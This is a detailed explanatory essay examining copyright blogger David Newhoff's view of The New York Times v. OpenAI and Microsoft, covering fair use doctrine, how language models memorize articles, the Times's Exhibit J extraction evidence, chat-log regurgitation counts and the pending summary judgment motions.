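# David Newhoff on The New York Times v. OpenAI and Microsoft

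## Newhoff's reading of the lawsuit

David Newhoff is a writer and copyright advocate who runs The Illusion of More, a blog on copyright and the technology industry. In January 2024 he wrote there about the lawsuit the New York Times had just brought against Microsoft and OpenAI, the maker of the chatbot ChatGPT. He thought it was arguably the strongest copyright case so far against an AI developer and expected it to end in a large licensing deal, but he found it hard to say what this meant for journalism. In November 2026 the case was still undecided, with motions pending for summary judgment (a ruling before trial on questions where no material fact is in dispute).

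Newhoff is not a party to the case. He started the blog in 2012, and his first book, *Who Invented Oscar Wilde?*, which he discussed on the radio programme Lost in the Stacks (2021), deals with a photograph that helped shape modern American copyright. He has also worked for creators' rights, and his author biography for the book lists the Copyright Alliance in Washington and CreativeFuture in Los Angeles, two groups that campaign for them. In *Things We Don't Need*, posted on The Illusion of More in the last days of December 2023, he wrote that "we do not need computers to make artistic works", and in a footnote he already listed the Times's suit as one of two with compelling evidence of AI output substantially similar to protected works. None of this makes him wrong about the case, but one would expect him to side with the Times, so the doubts he admits deserve at least as much attention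 as his conclusion.

### The complaint

The New York Times' *Complaint* (2023) opened the case on 27 December 2023 in the federal court for the Southern District of New York. The defendants were Microsoft, the nonprofit OpenAI, Inc. and seven related OpenAI companies. Microsoft had invested at least $13 billion in OpenAI, and the Times alleged that it also ran the cloud computers used for the copying and training.

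The Times alleged that the defendants had built their large language models by copying millions of its articles, and had given its material more emphasis than other sources. A large language model is a program that learns from enormous amounts of text to predict which words come next. The Times also objected that ChatGPT and Microsoft's Bing Chat (later Copilot) could recite its articles verbatim, summarise them closely and imitate their style. It made a separate complaint about Bing's search index, which copies its website and is used to produce answers with much longer excerpts and summaries than an ordinary search engine returns. It also alleged that the tools attributed false information to it.

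The Times sought to hold the defendants responsible for "billions of dollars" in statutory and actual damages. Actual damages compensate for a proven loss. Statutory damages fall within a range set by law, and a copyright owner can claim them without proving the amount of its loss. The Times had more than three million registered works that could count toward damages. It told the court that it had first tried for months to negotiate an agreement that would pay it fair value, like those it had reached with Google, Meta and Apple for other products, but the talks had failed.

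The case has narrowed somewhat since then. OpenAI's running list of filings, *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit*, includes an order of 6 August 2026 in which the court "once again" dismissed claims.

### The reproduction right and fair use

The U.S. Copyright Act gives the owner of a work several exclusive rights. The most important here is the reproduction right in section 106(1), under which only the owner may copy the work or allow others to. This right covers the wording of a news story but not the facts in it, which anyone may use. A chatbot that reports an event in its own words may therefore draw readers away from a newspaper without infringing its copyright, which is one reason verbatim output matters so much in this case.

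Someone who has copied without permission can still plead fair use, a defence that judges decide case by case on four factors. The first is the purpose of the copying, and in particular whether it was transformative, meaning that it had a new purpose or character. The second is the nature of the original, with somewhat thinner protection for factual writing than for fiction. The third is how much was copied. The fourth is the effect on the market for the original, where the classic harm is substitution, meaning that people use the copy instead. No single factor is decisive, and judges may apply the test separately to different acts by the same company. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Fair Use* (2025), in a suit by book authors against the AI company Anthropic, assessed copies made to train models separately from copies kept in a central library.

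Google Books is the standard example of a use that passes. Google scanned millions of books without permission to build a search tool. In 2015 the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, ruled that this was fair use, largely because the tool gave people information about the books that they could not otherwise get. Searchers saw only snippets and could not read a whole book.

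The Supreme Court reached the opposite result in 2023 on Andy Warhol's silkscreen of the musician Prince, made from a photograph by Lynn Goldsmith. The Warhol Foundation had licensed the silkscreen to a magazine to illustrate an article about Prince, a purpose the photograph could also serve. The Court ruled on the first factor alone and held that it weighed against the foundation. ILN IP Insider's *Missed Anthropic Perspectives & Mixed AI Meta-Phors Cloud Copyright Law* (2025) explains that when the two uses share much the same purpose and the later one is commercial, that factor will probably weigh against fair use unless the copier has some other justification.

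AI developers want courts to follow Google Books, where the fair use defense succeeded, while copyright owners want them to follow Warhol, where it failed. Before the Times sued, Newhoff argued on The Illusion of More that Google's tool told human readers something about the books in it, whereas training on creative works "informs" only the machine. He acknowledged in a footnote that some of this was oversimplified.

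### The January 2024 post

Newhoff first gave his three verdicts on *Keen On*, the podcast of the writer and broadcaster Andrew Keen, and wrote them up a week later in *Recent AI Copyright Lawsuits Are About More than Compensation for Authors*, on The Illusion of More. He argues for some more fully than others. He defends his claim about the strength of the case in one dense paragraph. He gives no price or terms for the licensing deal and doesn't explain why OpenAI would rather pay than fight, though the failed talks described in the complaint show that the Times was willing to sell. Most of the rest of the article is about his uncertainty over journalism.

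Before discussing the Times's evidence, Newhoff says that generative AI plainly threatens authors, but that US copyright law is "not quite designed to address the full scope" of that threat. Copyright encourages authorship by protecting particular works against particular kinds of infringement. A technology could damage writing as an occupation without infringing the copyright in any one book or article. The broader social dispute therefore has to be argued as a narrow legal question, whether machine learning on protected works violates the reproduction right.

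Newhoff thinks the Times could use that opening because it had shown ChatGPT's output matching its own articles almost word for word. The fullest collection is Exhibit J, in which The New York Times (2023) presented 100 articles that GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, continued largely verbatim from their opening sections. Newhoff draws two conclusions from this evidence. First, the matching text shows that reproduction is taking place in the model, which makes a solid claim of infringement. Second, because the text reaches users, it can substitute for lawful access to the Times's journalism, which undermines the fair use defence. For the second conclusion, he also had a precedent from the Second Circuit, which had ruled against TVEyes, a service that made too much of Fox News's material available.

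In this argument, the same pages both prove the claim and answer the defence, but the two parts are not equally well supported or equally important.

The inference from output to copying is strong, because a program that has never processed an article will not produce long stretches of it by chance. But "reproduction" could mean the copy a developer makes to train on an article, the copy a chatbot makes when it prints the text for a user, or perhaps a copy contained in the trained model itself, as Newhoff's wording implies. Near-verbatim output is good evidence of the first and is itself an example of the second. Whether the model legally counts as a copy is a further question. According to the Times, the defendants publicly defended their unlicensed training as transformative and therefore fair, rather than contesting that they had copied articles for it. If that is the real dispute, proof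 of copying allows the Times to bring its claim but does little to win it, and the case depends more on substitution.

This part of the argument is easier to challenge. Two texts side by side show what a reader could obtain from ChatGPT, but not how many readers did obtain it or whether they would otherwise have visited the Times or paid for a subscription. The Times alleged that it was losing subscription, licensing, advertising and affiliate revenue, but an allegation in a complaint still has to be proved. Newhoff moves directly from saying that the output could replace the article to saying that it serves as a substitute, and a court need not accept the second claim without further evidence.

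A second gap is between the output and the training, which a judge could treat as separate uses. A recited article might then infringe even if the training was fair, because most of what the model does has nothing to do with reciting articles. The Times tried to preempt this reasoning by arguing that copying works to produce outputs that compete with them cannot be fair. Newhoff assumes something similar. The position is respectable after Warhol, but it is a legal argument that matching paragraphs cannot settle, however many there are. *Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up* (Axios, 2026) reported that the Times was still making the substitution argument in September 2026 and asking the court to follow the Supreme Court and the Second Circuit over recent lower-court rulings. By then, the Justice Department had filed a brief supporting OpenAI.

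Newhoff's comments on other plaintiffs show that he uses "strongest" to describe the evidence. The nonfiction authors Nicholas Basbanes and Nicholas Gage had sued the same two companies on 5 January 2024 without any side-by-side evidence. He called suits of this sort "the real nail-biter cases" because he thought their cause was just but their proof was weaker. He considered the music publisher Concord's suit against Anthropic better documented, like the Times's. Newhoff does not suggest that the Times had found a better theory of why training is unlawful, or that a win for the Times would also bring the authors a win.

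He also saw how the advantage might disappear. OpenAI, he wrote, might change its model so that it no longer reproduced articles. That would not remedy past infringement, but it might satisfy copyright law from then on. It plainly did not satisfy Newhoff, because a model that cannot repeat good reporting has to give the reader something else. He imagined one trained on all the solid reporting about Israel and Palestine, along with mediocre editorials and the noise of social media, and asked why the resulting blend should be more informative than the work of a veteran journalist. He feared that chatbots would do what recommendation algorithms had done on YouTube and Facebook, only more efficiently. He offered these worries about the quality of public information as reasonable guesses, without evidence about how people use chatbots. They explain why the third verdict stayed open, since the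 news could still get worse even if the Times won everything it asked for.

### What Newhoff wrote afterwards

He held to his initial judgment for at least some months. In *The Campaign to Defend Generative AI*, a post on The Illusion of More, he called the Times's suit "arguably the most solid claim to date", again because the model had reproduced material it was trained on. The post dates from about the middle of 2024, since it appeared shortly after one written during Donald Trump's "hush money" trial, which ran from April to May that year.

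Newhoff also qualified his enthusiasm a little, advising readers to watch the cases in which reproduction is less evident, because courts there may have to examine more thoroughly whether machine learning is a purpose that favours fair use. A court shown pages of copied articles could find for the Times on the outputs and say little about training. The strength of the Times's evidence may therefore make its case less useful to other authors, who want the training question answered.

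After that, there is little record of Newhoff discussing this lawsuit. He republished several posts between May and July 2025, including one on the Anthropic ruling, but none of their titles refers to the Times. He did, however, develop his January 2024 reservation into a separate position. In *The Courts Should Embrace the Novelty of Generative AI in Copyright Law*, published on The Illusion of More in July 2025, he argued that generative AI can harm authorship itself even where it harms no specific work in the way judges usually measure. He wanted courts to read the fourth fair use factor broadly enough to count this harm. Part of the case for that reading is market dilution, the disputed theory that AI output hurts authors by flooding the market even when it copies none of their text.

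Newhoff conceded that the industry's objection to the theory "has some merit under traditional fair use analysis", which considers little beyond the works in the suit. He acknowledged that he was asking judges to break new ground. He thought the need for this was perhaps greatest in cases where an AI product puts out no unlawful copies, because those cases lack the kind of evidence the Times had.

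## Prompted outputs as proof of copying

The first half of Newhoff's inference is that if ChatGPT prints a Times article almost word for word, someone must have copied that article to build ChatGPT. Within two weeks of the lawsuit, OpenAI objected that the Times had manipulated OpenAI's software to get the matching text. The strength of that objection depends on how a language model comes to contain a text.

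### How a model memorizes a text

A court's *Opinion and Order* (2025) describes how OpenAI, to train its models, copies articles, books and scraped web pages into its storage systems and breaks the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. The model then predicts tokens that the training software hides from it. After each prediction, the software adjusts the model's parameters, the enormous set of numbers that determines its predictions, to make the right token slightly more probable next time.

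A sentence that occurs once in the training data usually changes the model's parameters very little. If the same sentence occurs on dozens of websites, each copy adjusts the parameters in the same direction, and the model may assign a very high probability to each next word. Given the opening, it can then produce the rest one token at a time, even though it doesn't store the article as a file.

Some arithmetic shows why a long match is so hard to explain any other way. Suppose a model gives each correct next token a probability of 90%, far better than anyone could manage with an unfamiliar news story, and picks its tokens according to those probabilities. Its chance of getting 200 tokens right in a row is 0.9^200, or less than one in a billion. At 99% per token the chance rises to about 13%, and at 99.9% to about 82%. A long verbatim passage therefore means the model was close to certain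 of nearly every token.

Earlier research reviewed by Freeman, Rippe and colleagues (2024) in *Exploring Memorization and Copyright Violation in Frontier LLMs* found that repetition is the main known cause of this near-certainty. Memorization is still hard to predict. The law professor Matthew Sag, in *The Fallacy of Compression*, calls it uneven and incidental, and adds that when a model encounters a text during training can also matter. A model may reproduce one article almost in full but show no sign of having memorized another from the same newspaper.

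Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024), in *The Files are in the Computer*, distinguish three things that the parties often conflate. Memorization happens during training and is a property of the finished model. Regurgitation is the appearance of memorized text in an output, whether or not the user wanted it. Extraction is getting that text from the model by deliberately prompting for it. On this account, a determined user can reveal that a model has memorized an article but cannot cause the memorization.

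### How the Times made Exhibit J

Exhibit J shows article text that the Times's testers extracted from GPT-4. They gave the model the first part of each article and compared its continuation with the rest, printing the identical words in red. The words in the prompt did not count towards the match.

The third entry is one of the clearest. It uses a June 2020 report that a Russian military intelligence unit had offered Taliban-linked militants bounties for killing coalition troops. The prompt is the article's first 21 words, ending with "coalition". GPT-4 returned 178 words that match the original except for one missing "that". The first 153 words, or about 1,000 characters, match exactly. Anyone might have guessed the next word, "forces", but could hardly have guessed the later phrase "revenge on turncoats".

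Other entries are messier. A seven-word prompt produced several paragraphs of a story about the facial recognition company Clearview AI, while the prompt for an article on Apple's factories ran to more than 230 words. When GPT-4 reproduced an investigation of taxi loans, it skipped a passage about the $855 million that New York City had made from taxi medallions. It followed a report on "murder hornets" closely for several paragraphs, but then described a meeting of two dozen scientists in Olympia instead of a man and his terrier finding a dead hornet. In *The next phase of the copyright-AI wars*, the economist Joshua Gans noticed such additions and omissions as soon as the Times sued, and they made him doubt that the case was a certain win.

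The errors in GPT-4's output help the Times on the narrower question of copying, even though they make the model a poor way to read the paper. A program that was fetching the article from the web would not have inserted a fictitious meeting, so the text must have come from the model's parameters.

The outputs in Exhibit J came through OpenAI's developer interface, although Newhoff wrote of articles coming out of ChatGPT. The interface lets a programmer choose the model version, set how random its answers are and give it standing instructions. The complaint documents the behaviour of ChatGPT, the consumer product, separately and with fewer examples. In one, the user complained that the paywall had shut them out of a Times article and asked for its text one paragraph at a time. When GZERO Media tried the same approach after the lawsuit, ChatGPT refused to provide the copyrighted text.

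The paywall request looks much more like something a reader might do, but ChatGPT examples need more care as evidence of training because, from May 2023, the chatbot could search the web through a feature called Browse with Bing. Text it has just fetched from a website is not evidence of what OpenAI trained it on, so only outputs produced without browsing support the claim that OpenAI used the text in training.

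### The charge of manipulation

OpenAI (2024) first replied on 8 January 2024, in a public statement called *OpenAI and journalism*. It described regurgitation as a "rare bug" that it was working to eliminate, and complained that the Times had refused to share examples during their negotiations. It said the Times seemed to have manipulated its prompts, often by including long excerpts from the articles. Since the models did not usually respond as the Times suggested even then, OpenAI concluded that the newspaper had either instructed them to regurgitate or picked its examples from many attempts. It also pointed out that the articles were years old and had spread across other websites.

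OpenAI used harsher language seven weeks later, in its 26 February motion to dismiss (OpenAI, 2024). It told the court that the Times had "paid someone to hack" its products and had needed "tens of thousands of attempts" to produce Exhibit J. It alleged that this person had exploited a bug with deceptive prompts that broke its terms of use. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Says New York Times 'Hacked' ChatGPT to Build Copyright Lawsuit* (2024) noted that OpenAI did not name the person or accuse the Times of breaking any anti-hacking law. "Hack" here seems to mean only prompting a product in a way its maker prohibits.

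The New York Times' *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to OpenAI Defendants’ Partial Motion to Dismiss* (2024) called the accusation "as irrelevant as it is false". The Times said it had prompted GPT-4 with the first few words or sentences of its articles, and had to test the model only because OpenAI did not disclose its training data. It also noted that the company had not asked the court to dismiss the main claim, which concerned copying to train and run OpenAI's latest models.

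Both sides described the prompts selectively. The phrase "a few words or sentences" fits the Clearview and bounty entries, and "lengthy excerpts" fits the one about Apple. The number of attempts is harder to check because the introduction to Exhibit J explains how the Times produced its hundred successes but doesn't give the number of failures.

Suppose OpenAI was right, and the Times made 30,000 attempts to get its 100 examples. A success rate of one in 300 would be good evidence that ordinary users rarely see such text and that the Times's selection was unrepresentative, but very weak evidence that GPT-4 had not memorized the articles. In the example above, with a 90% chance of getting each token right, the chance of producing a correct 200-token passage even once in 50,000 attempts is below one in 25,000. Repeated prompting doesn't cause GPT-4 to memorize an article, so the charge of manipulation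 doesn't refute the first half of Newhoff's inference.

OpenAI's remark about other websites matters because the model could have learned the text from copies there. Such copies exist. The motion cites a Times story about a woman pushed into a subway train and a version of it that the Seattle Times carried two days later. If many newspapers and blogs repeated this article, that would also explain why GPT-4 memorized it and not the articles around it.

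But OpenAI's filing shows that the company took text directly from the Times as well. To train GPT-2, it collected web pages that people had linked to on a social media platform, and the Times's site was among the 15 largest sources by volume. For GPT-3, it used an expanded version of that collection together with Common Crawl, a vast archive of the web. OpenAI stressed that Times articles were a tiny part of the whole, which concedes that it copied them. The Times said in its reply that OpenAI had not disclosed the makeup of the data behind GPT-3 and later models, so nobody outside the case can say which copy of a given article influenced GPT-4.

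The other copies may not matter much for infringement. Copyright protects the wording of an article wherever it appears, and the Seattle Times's right to run a story would not by itself give OpenAI permission to copy it. The other copies matter more for harm, since a reader who can find an article free elsewhere has less need to get it from a chatbot.

Newhoff appears never to have answered the manipulation charge. He posted *“Fair Use” is Not a Great Business Plan* on The Illusion of More the week after OpenAI's January statement. In it, he doubted that the court would find fair use in the Times's case, but he did not discuss how the newspaper had obtained its examples.

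OpenAI's promise to fix the bug has itself become a subject of the litigation. The New York Daily News' *Judge slams key OpenAI witness in copyright infringement case for ‘hazy recollections’* (2026) reports that Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered the witness who testified about OpenAI's efforts to limit copying to sit for another three and a half hours of questioning. She found that he had failed to answer "even the simplest questions" at his first deposition in January 2026.

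### What extraction experiments have found

The lawsuit led at least one group of outside researchers, Freeman and colleagues, to run the test themselves. For a December 2024 paper, they assembled three sets of Times articles: 99 from Exhibit J, 100 arbitrary ones published by 27 December 2022, which GPT-4 had probably been trained on, and 90 from July 2024 or later, which it could not have been trained on. They used three different prompts to ask the model for each article. The third was closest to the Times's method because it included the article's opening. Their main measure was the longest unbroken stretch of characters the output shared with the original. They excluded every case in which the model refused or a filter blocked its answer.

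| Articles | Mean longest match, first prompt | Mean longest match, third prompt | Left out, first prompt | Left out, third prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From Exhibit J | 65 characters | 70 characters | 53% | 69% |
| Arbitrary, older | 33 characters | 31 characters | 3% | 4% |
| Published after training | 29 characters | 27 characters | 1% | 0% |

The new articles supply a baseline, because any match with them must come from common phrases and names. Arbitrary older articles scored only about four characters higher, well within the variation between articles. On this test, GPT-4 had memorized almost nothing of a typical Times article. The articles in Exhibit J scored twice as high, at 65 characters, but that is only ten or eleven words.

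Freeman and colleagues could not reproduce the near-exact passages of about 2,000 characters that they understood the Times to have obtained. They suggested that OpenAI had changed the model since the lawsuit, that the Times had not described its full set-up, or that a randomness setting explained the difference. They concluded that the complaint gave an incomplete picture of how much ChatGPT memorizes.

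That conclusion is fair for articles in general, but the low score for the Exhibit J articles is misleading. The researchers had to leave out more than half of them, and a filter that detects long word-for-word matches blocked many of the answers. The average therefore covers mainly the articles that GPT-4 did not begin to recite. Freeman and colleagues took the filter as an implicit admission that the model was generating verbatim text. OpenAI had apparently made the text harder to extract without removing it from the model.

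Comparable models from Meta, Mistral and Anthropic reproduced more text than OpenAI's did, and larger models reproduced more than smaller ones. The matches peaked at prompts of roughly 100 to 200 tokens, which weakens any suggestion that the Times could have extracted whatever it wanted by entering enough of an article.

Failing to extract a text is also weak evidence that the model has not memorized it. Nicholas Carlini, who worked on an early experiment with GPT-2, has complained that people cite the 600 examples it recovered as though they were everything the model had memorized. His team checked each one by hand and stopped looking once it had shown that the problem existed.

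In 2025 researchers recovered far longer texts from Llama 3.1 70B, a model that Meta had released for anyone to download. Given just the first few words of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, the model produced nearly the entire novel. The researchers also recovered more than 10,000 verbatim words of "The Case for Reparations", Ta-Nehisi Coates's essay for the Atlantic, which is perhaps the closest parallel to a Times article. Yet in Kadrey v. Meta, a suit by book authors, an expert could not get more than fifty words and punctuation marks of the plaintiffs' books out of any Llama model, as the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) recounts. The two findings are compatible if memorization is as uneven as Sag describes, because a famous novel appears in far more places online than most books do.

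The newest work suggests that safeguards can hide how much commercial models retain. Authors Alliance's *On Memorization* (2026) discusses *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, an experiment in which models reproduced large parts of copyrighted books after fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of examples). Ordinary readers would not go to such trouble, so the result has little bearing on how people use chatbots, but it makes it harder to treat a chatbot's refusal as proof that its model has retained nothing. In February 2026 the Financial Times' *AIs can generate near-verbatim copies of novels from training data* quoted Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye, a professor at Imperial College London, as saying there was growing evidence that memorization was "a bigger thing than previously believed".

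### Whether the model contains a copy

Newhoff's remark about reproduction inside the model resembles a claim in the complaint. The New York Times (2023) alleges that the GPT models hold memorized articles "encoded into their parameters" and that these are themselves unauthorised copies or derivative works.

AI companies have long denied that their models contain copies of the training data. Google told the US Copyright Office in 2023 that a model contains no such copy in any format. At the other extreme, Charlesworth (2025) argues that training is an algorithmic process for storing the works, and that talk of machines "learning" disguises this. Sag objects to that kind of argument because file compression discards the same sort of information from every file according to fixed rules, while a language model may keep one text and lose almost all of another. Neither general theory settles what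 to do about an article that a model demonstrably reproduces.

To make that case, the Times can draw on the Copyright Act, which defines a copy as a material object that fixes a work and from which people can perceive or reproduce it, if necessary with the aid of a machine. Cooper and Grimmelmann conclude that a model is a copy of whatever it has memorized. Mark Lemley, a Stanford law professor who has represented Meta and Stability AI, is less sure. Stanford Law School's *AI’s Memorization Crisis* quotes him as wondering whether a model contains a book or only instructions for making a copy on request. If judges decide that a model contains the book, copyright owners could ask them to order the model destroyed, and a developer might have to train a new one on licensed material.

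Two European courts reached opposite results within a week of each other in November 2025. In London, the photo agency Getty Images had sued Stability AI over the image generator Stable Diffusion. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith ruled that the model was not an "infringing copy" under UK law because it "does not store or reproduce any copyright works" (quoted in Gizmodo). She found that copying during training did not make the resulting parameters a copy.

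The Munich Regional Court ruled the other way on 11 November, in a suit against OpenAI by GEMA, the German society that collects royalties for songwriters. The case concerned GPT-4 and GPT-4o and the lyrics of well-known German songs, including Reinhard Mey's "Über den Wolken" (Verfassungsblog, 2025). The court found that the models had memorized the lyrics in a reproducible form. It held that both storing the lyrics this way and reproducing them in the chatbot's outputs infringed copyright. It ordered OpenAI to stop storing the lyrics and left damages for later.

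OpenAI used much the same defence in Munich as in New York, arguing that GEMA had "provoked" the outputs by systematic probing. Wolters Kluwer's *Copyright in Formaldehyde* sees some merit in this argument, at least for GPT-4o, where GEMA had set up specialised "lyrics expert" agents that a casual user would not have built. OpenAI still lost, which fits the view that the use of contrived prompts bears more on how often a model reproduces a work than on whether it has retained it.

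The two rulings conflict less than their outcomes suggest. MediaLaws' *GEMA v OpenAI* cautions that the courts had different evidence, and they were also applying different statutes. The London judge found that the model had never stored the photographs, while the Munich judges had screenshots of the lyrics. Exhibit J puts the Times closer to GEMA's position than to Getty's. But Open Future's *GEMA v OpenAI* (2025) stresses that the Munich court accepted that the European exception for text and data mining can cover AI training, as long as the training does not lead to memorization.

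The same Munich chamber later applied its reasoning to the music generator Suno, again treating memorization inside the model as reproduction. According to Conventus Law, it also applied American law to Suno's training in the United States and rejected fair use. That judgment was open to appeal when it came out, and a German court's view of fair use is unlikely to have much influence in New York. There is less American authority on whether memorization is reproduction. Taylor Wessing points out that the judge in Kadrey considered regurgitation only as a possible harm to the market and did not analyse whether Llama's parameters were themselves a copy.

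Newhoff suggests that OpenAI might comply in future by stopping the model from reciting the articles. If the New York court accepted the Munich view, that idea would need revising, because a filter that blocks the text leaves the articles in the model.

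## Chat records and court rulings on substitution

Newhoff relied on the Second Circuit's 2018 decision in Fox News v. TVEyes for the second half of his inference, that ChatGPT's output can replace the newspaper. When he wrote, nobody outside OpenAI could say how often ChatGPT recited articles to ordinary users. The lawsuit has since produced some evidence, and the evidence about recited articles mostly weakens his argument.

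### Fox News v. TVEyes

TVEyes recorded more than 1,400 television and radio channels around the clock and made the broadcasts searchable by the words spoken in them. A client, typically a company or a press office, paid $500 a month to search for a term, such as its own name, and watch the clips where someone said it. Each clip lasted up to ten minutes, but clients could play as many as they wanted, save them and email them to others. On appeal, Fox challenged the clips but not the search tool.

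Newhoff called this use "slightly transformative", a fair if loose paraphrase of the opinion. The majority thought that helping clients find the few relevant minutes in weeks of television was modestly transformative, and concluded that the first fair use factor slightly favoured TVEyes. TVEyes still lost, because it gave clients practically everything of Fox's that they wanted to see. People were willing to pay for such a service, as was clear from TVEyes's own sales, so it was taking licence fees that belonged to Fox.

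The decision helps the Times, which also sells licences, because lost licensing income was enough for Fox's case and Fox did not have to prove that anyone had stopped watching its channel. But TVEyes played Fox's own footage, unaltered, whenever a client clicked on a clip, so the value of the precedent depends on how often ChatGPT reproduces articles in a similar way. OpenAI relies on Google Books in its main brief against the publishers and does not cite TVEyes there, although it leaves its general account of fair use to a companion brief in the book authors' cases.

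### Twenty-four matches in 20 million conversations

Four other groups of news plaintiffs now have cases alongside the Times's: the New York Daily News and seven other newspapers, the digital publisher Ziff Davis, the Center for Investigative Reporting, and The Intercept. The best-known figure from real ChatGPT use comes from OpenAI's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), filed on 4 September. OpenAI's expert searched 20 million ChatGPT conversations for the publishers' articles and found 24 instances of verbatim regurgitation, or about one per 833,000 conversations.

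The two sides nearly agree on this count. OpenAI reports that the experts for the Times and the Daily News group arrived at 0.00011%, or one in about 909,000. It also says that the longest matches anyone identified were 29 and 43 words long, whereas GPT-4 reproduced 153 consecutive words of the bounty story in Exhibit J. A 43-word match seems unlikely to lead a reader to cancel a subscription.

With only 24 cases, the true rate could be between roughly one in 560,000 and one in 1.3 million because of chance alone. This uncertainty matters much less than the doubts about which conversations went into the sample and what the experts counted.

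The conversations date from December 2022 to November 2024 and exclude temporary chats, deleted chats and Enterprise customers' chats, according to Anderson Kill's *AI Weekly Update for the Week of November 2, 2025* (2025). Nearly half of that period came after the Times had sued and OpenAI had promised to eliminate regurgitation. A low count of recited text could also reflect OpenAI's filter for it more than the behavior of the model or its users.

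Magistrate Judge Wang addressed that problem in March 2026 by ordering OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs from before the filter, as reported in Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). The logs came from two existing collections of 78 million and 10 million, according to the passage of her order quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Magistrate Judge Wang just issued an important ruling on discovery disputes* (2026).

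The earlier logs also seem to contain few regurgitations. The trade news site PPC Land reports that the parties' experts alleged 68 regurgitations in 108 million conversations. That is the original 20 million plus the 88 million earlier ones, so the experts apparently searched both sets. If 24 of the 68 came from the original sample, the other 44 came from the earlier conversations, a rate of one in two million. On those numbers, the filter doesn't explain the low rate. This calculation is tentative, because the experts may have counted differently or searched the two sets in different ways.

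The word "verbatim" excludes close paraphrases and detailed summaries. The 20 million conversations also include those of people who wanted a recipe or computer code, so the rate must be higher among people who wanted a news article, though there would still be only 24 cases. At the overall rate of 24 in 20 million, a billion conversations would produce about 1,200 cases. Some of those might infringe copyright, but they would not make much difference to a newspaper with more than 12 million subscribers.

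In a July 2026 motion for sanctions, the News Plaintiffs (2026) argued that the sample of chat logs was unfit for use. They alleged that OpenAI had deleted billions of conversations or made them unsearchable by compressing them, had replaced millions of the logs they requested, and had redacted the rest until they were "unusable". They asked the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the sample and to find that the full logs would have shown "substantial and systematic" regurgitation.

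Judges can draw such conclusions against a party that destroys evidence, so the motion could matter a great deal in court. It gives less reason to think that readers were getting articles this way. That would require the missing conversations to be very different from the surviving ones, which might happen if users deleted them just after getting around a paywall, but would not happen if the deletion were random.

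OpenAI's expert also submitted prompts about 710 randomly chosen articles and found no regurgitation in more than 68,000 outputs. The publishers' experts used more than 250 million prompts and included some models that the public cannot use. According to OpenAI, they recovered parts of fewer than 2.6% of the articles, and on average less than 4.4% of each of those articles, or about 44 words of a 1,000-word story. OpenAI contrasts this with Google Books, where the plaintiffs extracted 16% of a book and still lost. The results fit Freeman and colleagues' finding that GPT-4 had memorized little of a typical Times article.

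### Answers that save readers a visit

If ChatGPT rarely recites articles, the publishers have to show that it replaces those articles in another way. The New York Times' *Third Amended Complaint* (2026) describes products that "substitute for The Times and steal audiences away from it".

ChatGPT is most likely to do this through Browse, its web search. It sends Bing a search query based on the user's question and gets back links with short snippets. It then selects pages that look relevant, fetches their content, and writes an answer with links to its sources. These pages can contain that morning's news, while the training data is mostly old. OpenAI says more than 96% of the alleged copying through Browse involved only the Bing snippets.

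The publishers' evidence on lost visits is suggestive but incomplete. PPC Land reports that Microsoft recorded lower click-through rates from Copilot than from ordinary Bing search on the Times, Daily News and Ziff Davis sites, but the figures are blacked out in the public version of the brief. The publishers also cite Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites. Its chief executive said that by June 2025 OpenAI was scraping 1,500 pages for every visitor it sent back, compared with 18 for Google. That ratio shows how little publishers get in return, but not how many ChatGPT users would otherwise have visited their sites. The plaintiffs also list chatbots by outside developers on OpenAI's platform with names like "Bypass Paywall" and "Remove Paywall", which at least suggests that some people wanted a substitute.

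PPC Land's coverage includes one causal estimate, from a randomised study which found that Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, cut clicks to publishers by 39.8%. AI Overviews appear where people used to find links, so the result may not apply to ChatGPT, but it does make the publishers' general claim plausible.

OpenAI's economist, Avi Goldfarb, compared individual users' behaviour and found that adopting ChatGPT had no effect on their visits to the publishers' sites. OpenAI says that the publishers' experts criticised his analysis but offered none of their own. It also says that the Times's revenue has risen and its subscriptions have reached record levels. Goldfarb's comparison is harder to dismiss than the revenue argument, which is weak because the Times might have grown faster without ChatGPT. Jason Kint, who runs a publishers' trade association, similarly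 argues in *AI's promise does not justify using any means to build it* (2026) that company-wide growth does not answer questions about particular uses of particular works.

The publishers withdrew a study of their own in October, after the court granted OpenAI's motion. OpenAI had complained that the publishers' lawyers funded the study without disclosing it.

Even good evidence of lost visits would leave a legal problem, because copyright does not protect facts. The Second Circuit held in Google Books that a sale lost because a snippet supplied a fact generally does not count as harm. Judge Sidney Stein, who is hearing the New York cases, has already rejected some claims about news summaries. *In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation* (Hussain and Gordils, 2025) explains that he distinguished these summaries from detailed summaries of novels, which could take protected elements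 such as plot and characters. The news summaries took only unprotected material and differed from the articles in style, length and sentence structure.

Newhoff's inference is therefore incomplete, because ChatGPT seldom gives ordinary users verbatim text, and newspapers have much less power to stop summaries. The TVEyes ruling does not resolve this problem, because the company's clients were watching Fox's actual broadcasts.

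### The motions before Judge Stein

OpenAI, Microsoft and the publishers all moved for summary judgment on 4 September 2026. The publishers want Judge Stein to examine five stages of copying separately. Four are acquiring the articles, training on them, fetching them to answer questions, and printing them in outputs. The fifth is redacted, but Kint thinks it involves copies passing between OpenAI and Microsoft.

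The publishers' evidence on how OpenAI acquired articles includes a licensed collection of more than 1.8 million Times articles from 1987 to 2007. The licence allowed only non-commercial language education, research and technology development. Those limits could hurt OpenAI regardless of ChatGPT's output, so Newhoff's emphasis on outputs may have missed one of the publishers' better arguments.

The publishers begin their fair use argument with Warhol and substitution. They stress that the defendants must prove fair use, including the absence of harm to existing or potential markets. For now, they are pressing the claims about search answers and outputs only against Microsoft, because they think the same questions about OpenAI won't be ready to decide until the court resolves their sanctions motion. The court may therefore say little in its summary judgment ruling about the ChatGPT outputs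 that impressed Newhoff.

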